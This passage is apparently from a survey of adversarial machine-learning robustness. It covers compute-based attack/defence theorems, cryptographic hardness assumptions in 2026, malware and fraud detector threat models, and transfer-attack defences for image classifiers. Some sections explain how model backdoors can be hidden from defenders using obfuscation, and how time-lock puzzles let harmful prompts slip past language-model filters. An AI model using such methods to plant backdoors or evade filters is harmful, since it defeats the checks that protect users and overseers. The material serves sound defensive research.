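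The argument widens the gap by combining many of these formulas into one that requires solving a fraction of them midway between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and then combining many of those larger formulas. This produces formulas that almost always have a solution, but no fast algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding one. The argument requires that a fast program can generate examples for the task and check whether an input is allowed.

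An unconditional proof that a classifier has this kind of robustness would therefore also prove that P differs from NP, which is still an open question. Until someone settles it, a defender who relies on the attacker's limited computation also needs a hardness assumption. It is still unknown whether the gap would also give cryptographers a useful tool such as a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse.

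### When one side has much more computing power

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, remove the limit on how much the attacker may change an input and directly compare the attacker's and defender's computing power. They measure computing power by circuit size, which is roughly the number of elementary operations performed. The attacker submits a batch of any inputs, and the defender answers each one and may also flag it as suspicious.

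A transferable attack is a single method of producing batches that works against every defender up to a given size. Each defender answers a large share of the batch wrongly and flags it about as often as an ordinary batch. An adversarial defence consists of a model and a flagging rule. The defender publishes both, except for some private random bits. Against this defence, every attacker up to a given size either gets mostly right answers or has its batches flagged at a noticeably different rate from ordinary ones.

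For classification tasks that are easy enough to learn, Gluch and colleagues prove that, for any size $S$, some attacker or some defender of about size $S$ beats every opponent well below size $\sqrt{S}$. If $S = 10^{12}$, then $\sqrt{S} = 10^6$, so at least one side can use about a trillion operations to beat every opponent limited to well under a million. The theorem needs no hardness assumption, but it doesn't determine which side has this advantage in a particular task.

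The proof sets up a game between small attackers and small defenders. The defender's score is the chance of a right answer plus a measure of how well the flags separate attacks from ordinary inputs. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that each side has a best way to choose at random among its circuits. Lipton and Young later showed that choosing among relatively few circuits does almost as well. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of possible opponents. For circuits of size $\sqrt{S}$, that logarithm is roughly $\sqrt{S}$. Combining $\sqrt{S}$ circuits of size $\sqrt{S}$ gives a circuit of size $S$, which explains the quadratic gap.

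If the attackers do well in this game, their random mixture is a transferable attack. If the defenders do well, Gluch and colleagues use the defenders' mixture to check an ordinary trained model. The rule tosses a private coin, then either repeats the mixture's own flags or flags every input on which the mixture and the model disagree. Each input has only one right label, so a disagreement means that at least one of them is wrong.

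Gluch and colleagues regard both outcomes as good news, because the defender gets either a defence or a reason to stop looking for one. But the guarantees are weak. With one choice of constants, the attack makes small defenders wrong on only 21% of the batch, while changing the rate of flags by at most 2 percentage points. The corresponding defence either keeps errors to at most 54% or changes the rate of flags by at least 0.1 percentage points, a difference that could take around a million inputs to detect. Another choice lowers the defence's error bound to 25%, but the difference in flags may then be as small as 0.005 percentage points.

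The sizes are also unrealistic. The theorem requires that a circuit of size $\sqrt{S}/(4\log S)$ can learn the task. For $S = 10^{12}$, that is about 6,300 operations, far too few to train any useful image classifier. If learning a task takes $10^{18}$ operations, $S$ has to be about $3 \times 10^{41}$. A machine that had performed a billion billion operations per second since the beginning of the universe would still be far short of that number. The theorem is therefore more useful for understanding what kinds of contest are possible than for choosing a defence.

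Encryption gives a simple example of a task where the attacker wins. Each ordinary input contains a public key, an unencrypted bit, and the same bit encrypted with that key. The encrypted bit is the label, so a model that reads the unencrypted bit is always right on ordinary inputs. The attacker encrypts one random bit and puts an unrelated random bit in the unencrypted position. A defender who can't break the encryption is wrong half the time and can't tell the attack from an ordinary input. Gluch and colleagues show how to add a similar encrypted part to any classification task without changing the labels of its ordinary inputs.

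### Computing after the input arrives

The proof for classification fails for generative tasks because two valid answers to the same question may differ, so a disagreement no longer indicates an error. Gluch and colleagues construct a generative task that has neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence when the gap in computing power is slightly less than quadratic.

In this task, each input contains the current state of a long calculation whose steps must run in order, with a proof of how many steps it has completed. A valid answer to a state at step $\ell$ is a state at least $\sqrt{\ell}$ steps later, which at step $10^{12}$ means at least a million steps later. The defender may use about $S$ steps for training, but the published model must answer in far fewer than $\sqrt{S}$ steps.

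An attacker can defeat any such model by feeding its answers back to it as new questions. Even if each answer advances only by the minimum, about two million repetitions reach step $10^{12}$. At some point the model has to go beyond anything its training could have calculated in advance, and it doesn't have time to calculate the answer when asked. Half of all ordinary inputs are encrypted, so the attacker can encrypt the question that the model fails on, and the defender can't see that it is unusually far along. The attacker keeps the decryption key and can check the model's answers.

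A defender who may do more work after receiving the question can continue the calculation from the state the question contains. This takes slightly more than $\sqrt{S}$ steps, and the defender can do it without decrypting the question by using homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data. This defence withstands attackers of about size $S$, although no fixed model with the same training budget does. Gluch and colleagues prove a similar result for data, where a defender who trained on about $K$ examples benefits from seeing about $\sqrt{K}$ more after the attack arrives. They leave open whether generative tasks always have an attack or a defence at larger gaps, and whether classification tasks always have one or the other at smaller gaps.

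Some experimental evidence suggests that extra computation at this stage helps in practice. In experiments by Zaremba and colleagues (2025), which Gluch and colleagues summarise, models that reason before they answer became more robust to many kinds of attack when they could use more computation on each question. There were exceptions when the attacker could make the model reason less, divert its reasoning, or exploit an ambiguous policy. An attacker who can shorten the model's reasoning can remove the advantage of the extra computation.

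Other results that Gluch and colleagues cite also suggest caution. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the benefit depended on hiding the reasoning from the attacker and could reverse if the attacker saw it. McDonald and colleagues (2026) found that extra computation helped mainly on inputs where training had already made the model somewhat robust. For image classifiers, Croce and colleagues (2022) tested several defences that use extra computation on each input and found that none improved on fixed models once attackers adapted to the defence.

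The theorem shows only that computation done after the input arrives can provide robustness that no fixed model of the permitted size has. It doesn't explain these experiments because, as Gluch and colleagues acknowledge, their defender doesn't use the published model when it answers. The defender performs a separate calculation instead of reasoning for longer with the same model.

### Limits on the defender's computation

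The defender's computing power is limited too, and that limit can matter under hardness assumptions. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study an attacker who can alter the model. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a secret input, called the trigger, and almost exactly as before on everything else.

In their game, the attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original model $f$ from some family. A trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from that source. The attacker responds with a model $f^*$ from the same family that disagrees with $f$ on the trigger but agrees with it on all but at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to tell which pair it received.

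The defender can do better than guessing only because the attacker's method must work for a trigger the attacker did not choose. Suppose all inputs are equally likely, and every model in the family answers 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. If the attacker could choose $f$ after seeing the trigger, it could pick the model that answers 1 on the trigger as $f$, and a model that answers 1 on another random input as $f^*$. With or without a backdoor, the defender would then see a model that answers 1 on one random input and, almost always, 0 on the input in question, so it could only guess which case it was in.

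Whether this limit is realistic depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who sells a border agency a face recognition system and wants to get one particular smuggler through has to use the smuggler's face as it is, unless the attacker can give the smuggler patterned glasses. The attacker can then choose the trigger, and the guarantee doesn't cover that case.

With unlimited computing power, the defender fails with a probability of order $d\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the family's VC dimension. If $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in ten million, that is roughly 0.01%, up to a constant factor. The defender uses the suspect model's answers on a small random sample to predict its answer on the input in question, then compares the prediction with the actual answer. The sample has to be small so that it probably misses the altered inputs. The defender repeats this with new samples,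 and if most predictions differ from the model's actual answer, the input is probably a trigger.

Making those predictions may take too much computing. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists whenever a fast algorithm can learn the family, and that some families have a fast defence but no fast learning algorithm. For moderately sized decision trees, which answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, a defender can check a uniformly random input in the time it takes to run one tree.

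For general circuits of polynomial size, however, no fast defence exists if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. The main assumption is that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This technique rewrites programs so that, if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell which one a rewritten version came from. Christiano and colleagues combine it with a function whose outputs look random, which lets the attacker hide a changed answer in code that the defender can read but not understand. Restricting the attacker to a random trigger makes detection possible in principle, but the defender may still lack the computing power to detect the change.

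### Prompts that a faster filter cannot recognise

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a limit of this kind for filters on language models. A prompt filter reads each request and decides whether to pass it to the model. The result covers filters that accept nearly all innocent prompts and have less computing power than the model. The researchers consider the second condition reasonable because a filter as powerful as the model could replace the model.

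The proof depends on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until the reader has done a set amount of work. In the best-known version, the reader has to square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by the product of two large primes. The reader has to do these steps in sequence, but anyone who knows the two primes can skip most of them, so making a puzzle is quick.

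A program that writes innocent prompts makes random choices, and someone who knows the program can work out those choices from the finished text. The attacker runs the same program but replaces the random choices with the bits of a puzzle that contains a harmful request. Those bits look random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, so the prompt looks innocent. Ball and colleagues construct a language model that recovers the bits, solves the puzzle and follows the request. If time-lock puzzles exist, no filter that runs much faster than this model can distinguish the harmful prompts from innocent ones. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, the result extends to every filter that runs in polynomial time, and the proof only has to assume that one-way functions exist.

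The theorem shows that some language models can't be protected by a faster prompt filter. It doesn't show that any model in use is one of them, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their own model may behave in a contrived way. They defend such results by pointing to cryptography, where weaknesses that looked artificial have led to real thefts. That precedent is a good reason not to promise that a filter will catch everything, but it is little help in estimating how often a particular filter will fail.

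### Hardness assumptions in late 2026

All of these results except the one for classification tasks assume that certain problems are hard, and in 2026 several such assumptions turned out to be false. In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* refuted two standard hypotheses about running times. The first was that no algorithm can solve the 3SUM problem in much fewer than $n^2$ steps for sets of size $n$. The problem is to decide whether three sets of integers contain numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, one from each set, with $a + b = c$ (Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues, *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*). The second was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of $n$ points takes about $n^3$ steps.

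The new algorithms reduce the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, the first reduction saves about 1% of the steps if the constant factors are equal. Neither result threatens encryption or signatures, which need problems that take far more than $n^2$ or $n^3$ steps. The refutations are evidence that experts can be wrong about which problems are hard, but they don't affect any of the theorems described here.

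Attacks on cryptographic schemes bear more directly on the assumptions that defenders would use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that an AI model significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and found a better attack on a reduced version of the cipher AES. Neither finding affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the attack on a weaker version of HAWK runs in a few hours, so anyone can check that it recovers keys and signs messages. If a signature-checking classifier had used that version, an attacker could have signed altered inputs. The defender would then need a different signature scheme, but the theorem would still hold as long as some secure scheme exists.

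In November, Anthropic presented a quantum algorithm for certain problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. New encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers rely on such problems. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by outside cryptographers, the algorithm is much faster than earlier ones for extremely large problems but would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations to break even the smallest current standards. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack on any mainstream lattice system using an ordinary computer.

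CIRG also mention slightly faster attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve. The refutation is more relevant here than the attacks, because the short signatures of Garg and colleagues assume one-way functions that take exponential time to reverse. It gives defenders a reason to be less confident in assumptions this strong, though it doesn't directly rule out such functions, since rewriting one as a logic problem can make the problem much larger.

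The most serious news came in December, when Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at each company had independently discovered mathematical flaws in part of the internet's cryptography. The companies said the flaws don't affect the new US standards for resisting quantum computers, pose no immediate threat to the public, and are unrelated to the lattice results. They did not name the algorithms. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected (post quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Most older public-key cryptography is based on RSA or elliptic curves.

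If someone can factor large numbers quickly, RSA fails and so does the best-known time-lock puzzle, since anyone could then skip its steps. That would help the prompt filter, because the attacker in that theorem relies on the hardness assumption. Other time-lock puzzles might still work.

In July, Green considered the more drastic possibility that AI might undermine all the hard problems that cryptographers use, or that the world might turn out to be "Minicrypt", where one-way functions exist but secure public-key encryption doesn't (quoted in Willison, 2026). Some of the results would still hold in Minicrypt, because signatures need only one-way functions.

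| Result | Who benefits from the hardness | What it assumes | In Minicrypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that checks signatures (Garg and colleagues) | Defender | One-way functions that are very hard to reverse | Can still hold |
| Attack or defence for every easily learned classification task (Gluch and colleagues) | Neither | Nothing | Holds |
| Advantage of computing after the input arrives (Gluch and colleagues) | Defender | Homomorphic encryption and several other tools | Proof fails |
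| Backdoors that no fast defender can detect (Christiano and colleagues) | Attacker | Indistinguishability obfuscation and related tools | Proof fails |
| Prompts that no faster filter can detect (Ball and colleagues) | Attacker | Time-lock puzzles | Unclear |

The discoveries of 2026 don't justify abandoning hardness assumptions in general. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that stress-testing cryptography strengthens it. A scheme that survives attacks by strong AI models deserves more trust than one that nobody has tried to break. Very few limits on attackers of machine learning systems have been through comparable testing. Trust in a cryptographic scheme also doesn't transfer to an ordinary image classifier, because nobody has shown that fooling one requires solving any of the hard problems that cryptography relies on.

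If a defender finds a way to use such an assumption and the assumption later fails, the damage should be smaller than in encryption. The US National Security Agency warned in December, in the advisory that Tsai quotes, that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. But an attacker who learns to forge signatures in 2030 can't change the decisions a classifier made in 2026 or learn anything more from them. The defender has to replace the signature scheme before attackers can use the new method, which is easier if the system was designed to let the scheme be replaced.

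## Malware and fraud detectors

An attacker can send a malware detector any file, but only files that still run and cause the intended harm are useful. A fraudster can change only some fields of a card payment, and some of those changes cost money. A defender can therefore exclude from the set of attacks any input that would not work or would not be profitable. Unlike a limit on pixel changes, these exclusions rest on claims about the attacker's situation that people can check.

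### Changes that leave a working program

Most malware detectors first convert a program $z$ into a list of numbers $x = \varphi(z)$, called features, and give the classifier only that list. DREBIN, a detector for Android apps, uses features that each record whether an app contains a particular permission, web address or other component. Many published attacks change these numbers directly, but a real attacker has to deliver a program that produces the changed numbers.

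Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out formally what that requires. The attacker applies a sequence of changes $T$ to the program, and the result $T(z)$ has to meet four conditions:

- The attacker uses only available transformations, such as adding code but not removing it.
- The new program preserves the function of the old one, as judged by a chosen set of tests. Tests are needed because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically.
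- The new program is plausible, so a person who inspects it takes it for an ordinary one.
- The new program survives preprocessing, which means that the defender's other filters leave it unchanged. If an attacker disguises an app by adding a permission that it never uses, a filter that strips unused permissions undoes the attack.

These conditions don't all constrain a real attacker equally. The need for a working program is largely an enforced limit, since a phone won't run a broken app. The defender enforces the preprocessing condition by running the filters. The plausibility condition limits the attacker only if someone inspects the app. The list of available transformations is an assumed limit, because an attacker may think of a change that isn't on it.

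Because a detector's features depend on each other, changing them may produce values that no real program or activity could have. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the detection of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. One detector's features include the number of connections, the total bytes sent and the bytes per connection. If these are 10, 5,000 and 500, an attack that lowers only the total to 4,900 produces values that no real traffic could have, because the bytes per connection would have to be 490.

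Programs have the same problem, but the side effects are harder to predict. Suppose an attacker adds code to change the features by $\delta$. The code needs parameters and libraries, which change other features too. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as $\eta$, so the classifier receives $x + \delta + \eta$. The attacker usually can't calculate $\eta$ in advance, and it may help or hinder the attack.

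They also prove that a working attack exists only if some permitted change to the features fools the classifier. The converse holds if the attacker can produce every permitted change exactly, as with the pixels of an image file. So if a defender proves that no permitted change fools the classifier, no real program can fool it either, provided that the permitted changes include everything a real program can achieve. But the proof would also have to cover many combinations of feature values that no real program has.

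### Changes worth paying for

For records such as payments and loan applications, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, limit what the attacker is willing to spend. Let $c(x, x')$ be the cost of changing the record $x$ into $x'$, let $g(x)$ be the gain from a successful attack, and let $\tau$ be the smallest profit that the attacker will accept. The allowed set is then

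$$U(x) = \{x' \text{ feasible} : c(x, x') \le g(x) - \tau\}.$$

In their experiments, the total cost of an attack is the sum of the costs of changing each field, and the attacker can't change the gain. A cost can be assigned to switching from an Android phone to an iPhone, a change that ordinary distances can't sensibly measure. Raising a number can also cost more than lowering it.

One of their datasets contains legitimate and fraudulent card transactions. They price a change of device type at \$0.10, a change of email domain at \$0.20 and a change of card type at \$20, roughly what a card cost on US darknet markets. Suppose the attacker stands to gain \$15 and accepts any profit, however small.

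| Fields changed | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Device | \$0.10 | \$14.90 |
| Email | \$0.20 | \$14.80 |
| Device and email | \$0.30 | \$14.70 |
| Card | \$20.00 | −\$5.00 |
| Card and device | \$20.10 | −\$5.10 |
| Card and email | \$20.20 | −\$5.20 |
| All three | \$20.30 | −\$5.30 |

The four combinations that need a new card are unprofitable, so the classifier only has to withstand changes to the device and the email address. For a \$200 transaction, all seven combinations would be profitable. They would also be profitable for a fraudster who could use the same card for two \$15 purchases, because in the table the full price of the card is counted against a single purchase.

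The defender doesn't need exact costs, because a defence that holds for a low estimate also holds if the real costs are higher. But Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that their defences depend on good estimates of the attacker's costs, budget and gains. Their card price comes from real markets, which makes it better supported than a radius of 8/255, but they didn't test whether fraudsters stop where the model predicts.

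The simplest defence is to ignore every field that the attacker can change. On a dataset of Twitter accounts, this lowered average accuracy at detecting bots only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so a more elaborate defence was unnecessary. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5% for card fraud, and from 68.0% to 55.6% for loan defaults, where guessing would get about 50%.

On the card and loan data, Kireev and colleagues tried adversarial training instead. Models trained against a fixed budget resisted attackers who stayed within it, but attackers who spent more still made a profit. Against a \$30 budget on the card data, training reduced accuracy so much that ignoring the changeable fields worked better. On the loan data, training against the same \$4,000 budget for every applicant sometimes increased the attacker's profit. Letting the assumed budget rise with the size of the loan worked better. Training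 against attackers who wanted a profit of at least \$1 million reduced their success rate by 40% without affecting accuracy.

Finding a good, affordable change to one record took thousands of model runs, too slow for adversarial training. Kireev and colleagues therefore trained on a larger set of changes that is easier to search, although some of them produce impossible records, such as a payment from a device that is half Android phone and half iPhone.

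### Training on impossible inputs

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training on unrealistic attacks that take little compute to generate protects a model against realistic ones. For each task, they trained one model normally, one with unrealistic attack inputs, and one with the same number of realistic attack inputs. They then tested all three against realistic attacks. The table gives each model's robust accuracy.

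| Task | Ordinary training | Unrealistic attacks in training | Realistic attacks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.56% | 19.2% | 43.21% |
| News topics | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| Botnet "Neris" | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet "Rbot" | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet "Virut" | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

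For text, the unrealistic attack misspelled important words and the realistic one replaced them with synonyms. A proofreading program filtered out 87.4% of the successful misspelling attacks but only 7.31% of the synonym attacks. Training on misspellings helped a little against the synonym attack, but less than training on synonyms did, even with four times as many misspelled examples. Training on synonyms also protected the models against a second synonym attack.

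For botnets, the unrealistic attack was projected gradient descent, the method commonly used for images. None of its examples satisfied the known constraints on network traffic, yet training on them worked as well as training on realistic ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that both attacks relied mainly on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. The perfect scores cover only one realistic attack, so an attacker who exploited a different feature might still succeed. The Rbot detector was also poor to begin with, ranking a random botnet example as more suspicious than a random normal one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

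Training on unrealistic examples did almost nothing to protect the malware detector. The realistic attack, AIMED, altered Windows programs and ran each one in an isolated environment to check that it still worked. This took about 45 seconds per example, compared with 0.002 seconds for projected gradient descent. The detector was a random forest, which combines many decision trees and has no useful gradients, so the gradient attack had to be built on a separate neural network. This may explain part of why training on its examples failed. But a search method that needs no gradients did no better, with 75.75%, even though all its examples satisfied the constraints the researchers had specified. Raising the number of unrealistic examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference.

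The results suggest that training on unrealistic examples helps when they change the same features, in the same direction, as the real attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that a defender should train on a small number of unrealistic examples and stop if they don't help, because adding more won't help either. This rule is sensible, but it is based on only three kinds of task.

### Threat models borrowed from images

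The malware experiment also shows that a small-distance limit can be a poor fit for programs. On average, AIMED moved a program's features 42 times the distance to the nearest benign program that the detector classified correctly. A limit large enough to allow such changes would also include ordinary benign programs, which the model would then have to call malware.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) cites the argument of Apruzzese and colleagues that threat models taken from computer vision are unrealistic for network security, where inputs have to obey strict rules. Yet its own tests let the attacker shift every feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations. One of its datasets describes web addresses with features that take only two or three values, so a slightly shifted value matches no web address. Switching a yes-or-no feature that is on for half of the addresses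 changes it by two standard deviations, so the limit forbids the switch even if the attacker could make it easily.

Their results show that the choice of attack matters as much for these detectors as for images. They tested XGBoost, a popular method that combines decision trees, on phishing addresses. Averaged over a range of attack sizes, its accuracy was 98.0% under an attack that estimates gradients and 36.2% under one that tries random changes. A decision tree's output is constant except where it jumps, so the estimated gradients were mostly zero and didn't show the first attack how to change the input.

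### How much freedom to give a simulated attacker

If training allows too many changes, the model may learn to resist attacks that nobody would make. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues study this problem for spam and fake reviews in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025). They treat training as a game in which the defender first chooses a classifier and the attacker then alters messages to evade it. If several alterations work equally well for the attacker, the defender assumes the attacker will choose the most damaging one.

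An unrestricted attacker in this game may turn a message into nonsense. Benfield and colleagues start with a spam email that warns of a compromised account and asks the reader to click a link. A string of random letters evades their classifier better than a sensible rewording, but it would earn a spammer nothing. They therefore require the altered message to stay similar to the original. A language model represents each message as a list of numbers, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A minimum of 0.9 allows the rewording, which scores 0.992, and excludes the random letters, which score 0.735.

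The classifiers were trained on the earliest 2,000 messages in each dataset and tested on messages from later years. Real spammers and reviewers wrote the later messages, but they weren't trying to beat these particular classifiers. In the spam tests, a minimum similarity of 0.9, the loosest limit, consistently did worse than 0.99 or 0.999. The restricted method was only slightly more accurate than an unrestricted version, but its results varied much less across 100 random starting points. The main comparison used the best settings for each test year, which a defender couldn't know in advance. The simulated attacker directly changes the list of numbers that represents a message, so some altered messages may not correspond to any text.

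### Whether anyone will attack

A business also has to consider how likely an attack on its model is. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies have no immediate need for robust models. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy $A$, a robust one is less accurate by $z$, and a share $p$ of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$, and an error on an attack costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on other inputs. Both assumptions favour the robust model. Setting the expected losses equal gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

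$$z = \frac{p\,c_a\,A}{(1-p)\,c_n + p\,c_a}.$$

With 95% accuracy, attacks making up 1% of inputs, and equal costs, $z$ is 0.95 percentage points. Robust image classifiers typically lose far more accuracy than that, and the formula leaves out the extra cost of training them.

Raff and colleagues add that attackers usually have easier options. Malware authors can hide a program's contents with standard packing tools. An attacker with white-box access has probably broken into a company's systems already and could do more damage there. Companies can also make attacks harder without redesigning the model, for example by requiring a credit card to sign up, checking a random sample of decisions or retraining every few months.

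Their estimates of how often attacks occur are mostly their own judgement, and undetected attacks aren't recorded. They also acknowledge that treating all errors as equally harmful is unrealistic, since an honest borrower who shouldn't have got a loan may repay it but a fraudster won't. If an error on an attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the acceptable loss of accuracy rises to 8.7 points. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack but each successful attack does a thousand times as much harm as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss is 8.6 points. Rare attacks can therefore justify as much protection as common ones if they do enough harm.

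Attacks may also become cheaper or easier. In the card example, if the price of a card fell from \$20 to \$14, all four excluded attacks would become profitable. Pierazzi and colleagues had already built a tool that automatically disguised Android malware in a few minutes per app on average. Raff and colleagues themselves expect that as companies improve their other security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest route. They recommend that governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other firms' software treat robustness as a primary concern now.

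The argument from incentives is weakest for malware and fraud detectors, because these systems exist to stop people who are trying to get past them. One case Raff and colleagues review is Cylance, an antivirus product that used a list of trusted files to avoid false alarms. Anyone who had the software could work out what was on the list, and adding text from those files to malware made the detector classify it as harmless. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the only workable remedies here, since a company that sells antivirus software to the public can't keep attackers from studying it.

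## Image classifiers whose weights are secret

A company that runs an image classifier on its own servers can keep the weights secret, unlike a company that sells antivirus software, because users only upload a picture and get back a label. An attacker who can't see the weights has two main options. A query attack submits many slightly different versions of a picture and uses the answers to find out which changes help fool the classifier. A transfer attack alters a picture to fool another model that the attacker does have, in the hope that the secret model makes the same mistake.

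Transfer attacks are hard to stop from outside the model, because the company may see only one ordinary-looking upload. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PUBDEF*, therefore propose that the defender first use every protection the surrounding system offers, such as keeping the weights secret, returning labels without confidence scores, and watching for suspicious queries. The defender would then train the model only against the attacks those protections can't stop.

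### What the attacker may do

The attacker in this threat model has full access to every public model trained for the same task. The attacker doesn't know the defended model's weights or training data, can't train or fine-tune a network, and can submit altered pictures but can't refine them over many queries. The changes to each picture must also stay inside an $\ell_\infty$ ball.

| Limit on the attacker | Kind of limit | How it fails |
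|---|---|---|
| No access to the weights | Enforced, while the model stays on the defender's servers | Somebody leaks or steals the weights, or the company ships the model to users |
| Few useful queries | Enforced by caps and monitoring | The attacker opens many accounts or evades the monitor |
| No training | Assumed | The attacker has data and money |
| Small pixel changes | Assumed | The attacker alters the picture in some other way |

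In *Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models* (2023), Sitawarin and colleagues justify the third limit by saying that a suitable training set may not be public, or that training may cost more than the attack is worth. That is plausible for some private tasks, but it isn't true of the benchmarks they use, whose training sets anyone can download. They expect transfer attacks from public models to become the most common kind because these are the cheapest, but they cite no record of what real attackers do.

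### A finite list of attacks

Ordinary adversarial training has to recompute its attacks as the weights change. Here each attack pairs a source model with an attack method, neither of which depends on the defender's weights. With $s$ source models and $a$ methods, each picture has only $s \times a$ altered versions, which the defender can prepare before training starts. If one pass through the data in ordinary adversarial training takes one unit of computation, 50 passes take 50 units. PubDef, the method that Sitawarin and colleagues propose, takes about 26, of which 16 go to preparing attacks that the defender can reuse for later models.

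They introduce the method through a game. The attacker chooses one of four public models and attacks it with projected gradient descent. The defender has four networks, each trained against attacks from one of those models, and chooses one to classify the picture. A payoff matrix lists the defender's accuracy for each of the 16 combinations. Accuracy is high when the defender happens to choose the network trained against attacks from the model the attacker chose.

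A smaller, invented example shows why both sides should choose at random. Suppose there are two attacks and two networks, and each network gets 95% right against its own attack and 45% against the other. A defender who always uses the first network will face the second attack and score 45%. A defender who picks a network by coin toss scores 70% on average against either attack. In the actual four-by-four matrix, the defender scores 73.0% when both sides randomize optimally.

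The defender can do better by training a single network on all the attacks. For each training example, the loss is

$$\ell\big(h(x), y\big) + \sum_i \pi_i\, \ell\big(h(x_i), y\big),$$

where $x_i$ is the version of $x$ produced by attack $i$ and $\pi_i$ is the weight given to that attack. With equal weights, one network scored 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0% against the four attacks. It avoids the main weakness of the random choice, which often picks a network trained for a different attack. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the best strategies in this larger game, so equal weights may not be optimal.

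The choice of source models matters more than their number. Sitawarin and colleagues sort public models into four groups by how their developers trained them: normally, against $\ell_\infty$ changes, against $\ell_2$ changes, or to handle corrupted images. For CIFAR-10, they take one model from each group. Leaving out the corruption group lowered accuracy under the strongest attack from 88.6% to 56.9%, while training on all 24 available models instead of four raised it by only about one percentage point.

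### Results against 264 attacks

The main evaluation used 24 source models, half ordinary and half robust, and 11 attack methods, for a total of 264 attacks. The table shows each model's accuracy under its most damaging attack, and undefended models scored 0%.

| Images | Undefended, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked | PubDef, clean | PubDef, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
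| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 85.3% | 68.8% | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 76.2% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | 80.4% | 63.0% | 36.2% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

The last ImageNet figure is 62.3% if training weights all attacks equally. All the figures under attack are also higher than robust accuracy would be, because each is measured with a single attack on the whole test set, while an attacker who may submit several versions of a picture can try several attacks on it.

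PubDef trained on only three or four of the 264 attacks. Its accuracy under the strongest of all the attacks was lower than its accuracy on the ones it trained on by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet. This is good evidence that the defence carries over to new source models. However, for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the researchers replaced one training source after seeing how well attacks from other public models worked, so the models left out of training still had some influence on the defence.

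Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that the defence carries over because transfer attacks resemble each other. For three CIFAR-10 pictures, about 15 directions accounted for 90% of the variation among attacks from models trained against $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ changes. Fifteen is few in a space of 3,072 dimensions, but less striking because each group contained only 44 attacks per picture. Attacks from ordinary models were nearly at right angles to each other, so the explanation doesn't fit them well.

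### A fairer comparison with adversarial training

The adversarially trained ImageNet model in the table is apparently also among the 24 attack sources. If so, the strongest "transfer" attack on it was a white-box attack on the model itself. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists the same model with 34.96% accuracy under a white-box attack, close to the 36.2% in the table. The CIFAR-100 model also seems to be among its own attack sources, but the CIFAR-10 model isn't.

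A company that downloads a public robust model is exposed in this way, but it can avoid the exposure by training its own model and keeping it secret. Even so, PubDef under attack is as accurate on ImageNet as the adversarially trained model is on unaltered photographs, and it is more accurate on CIFAR-10.

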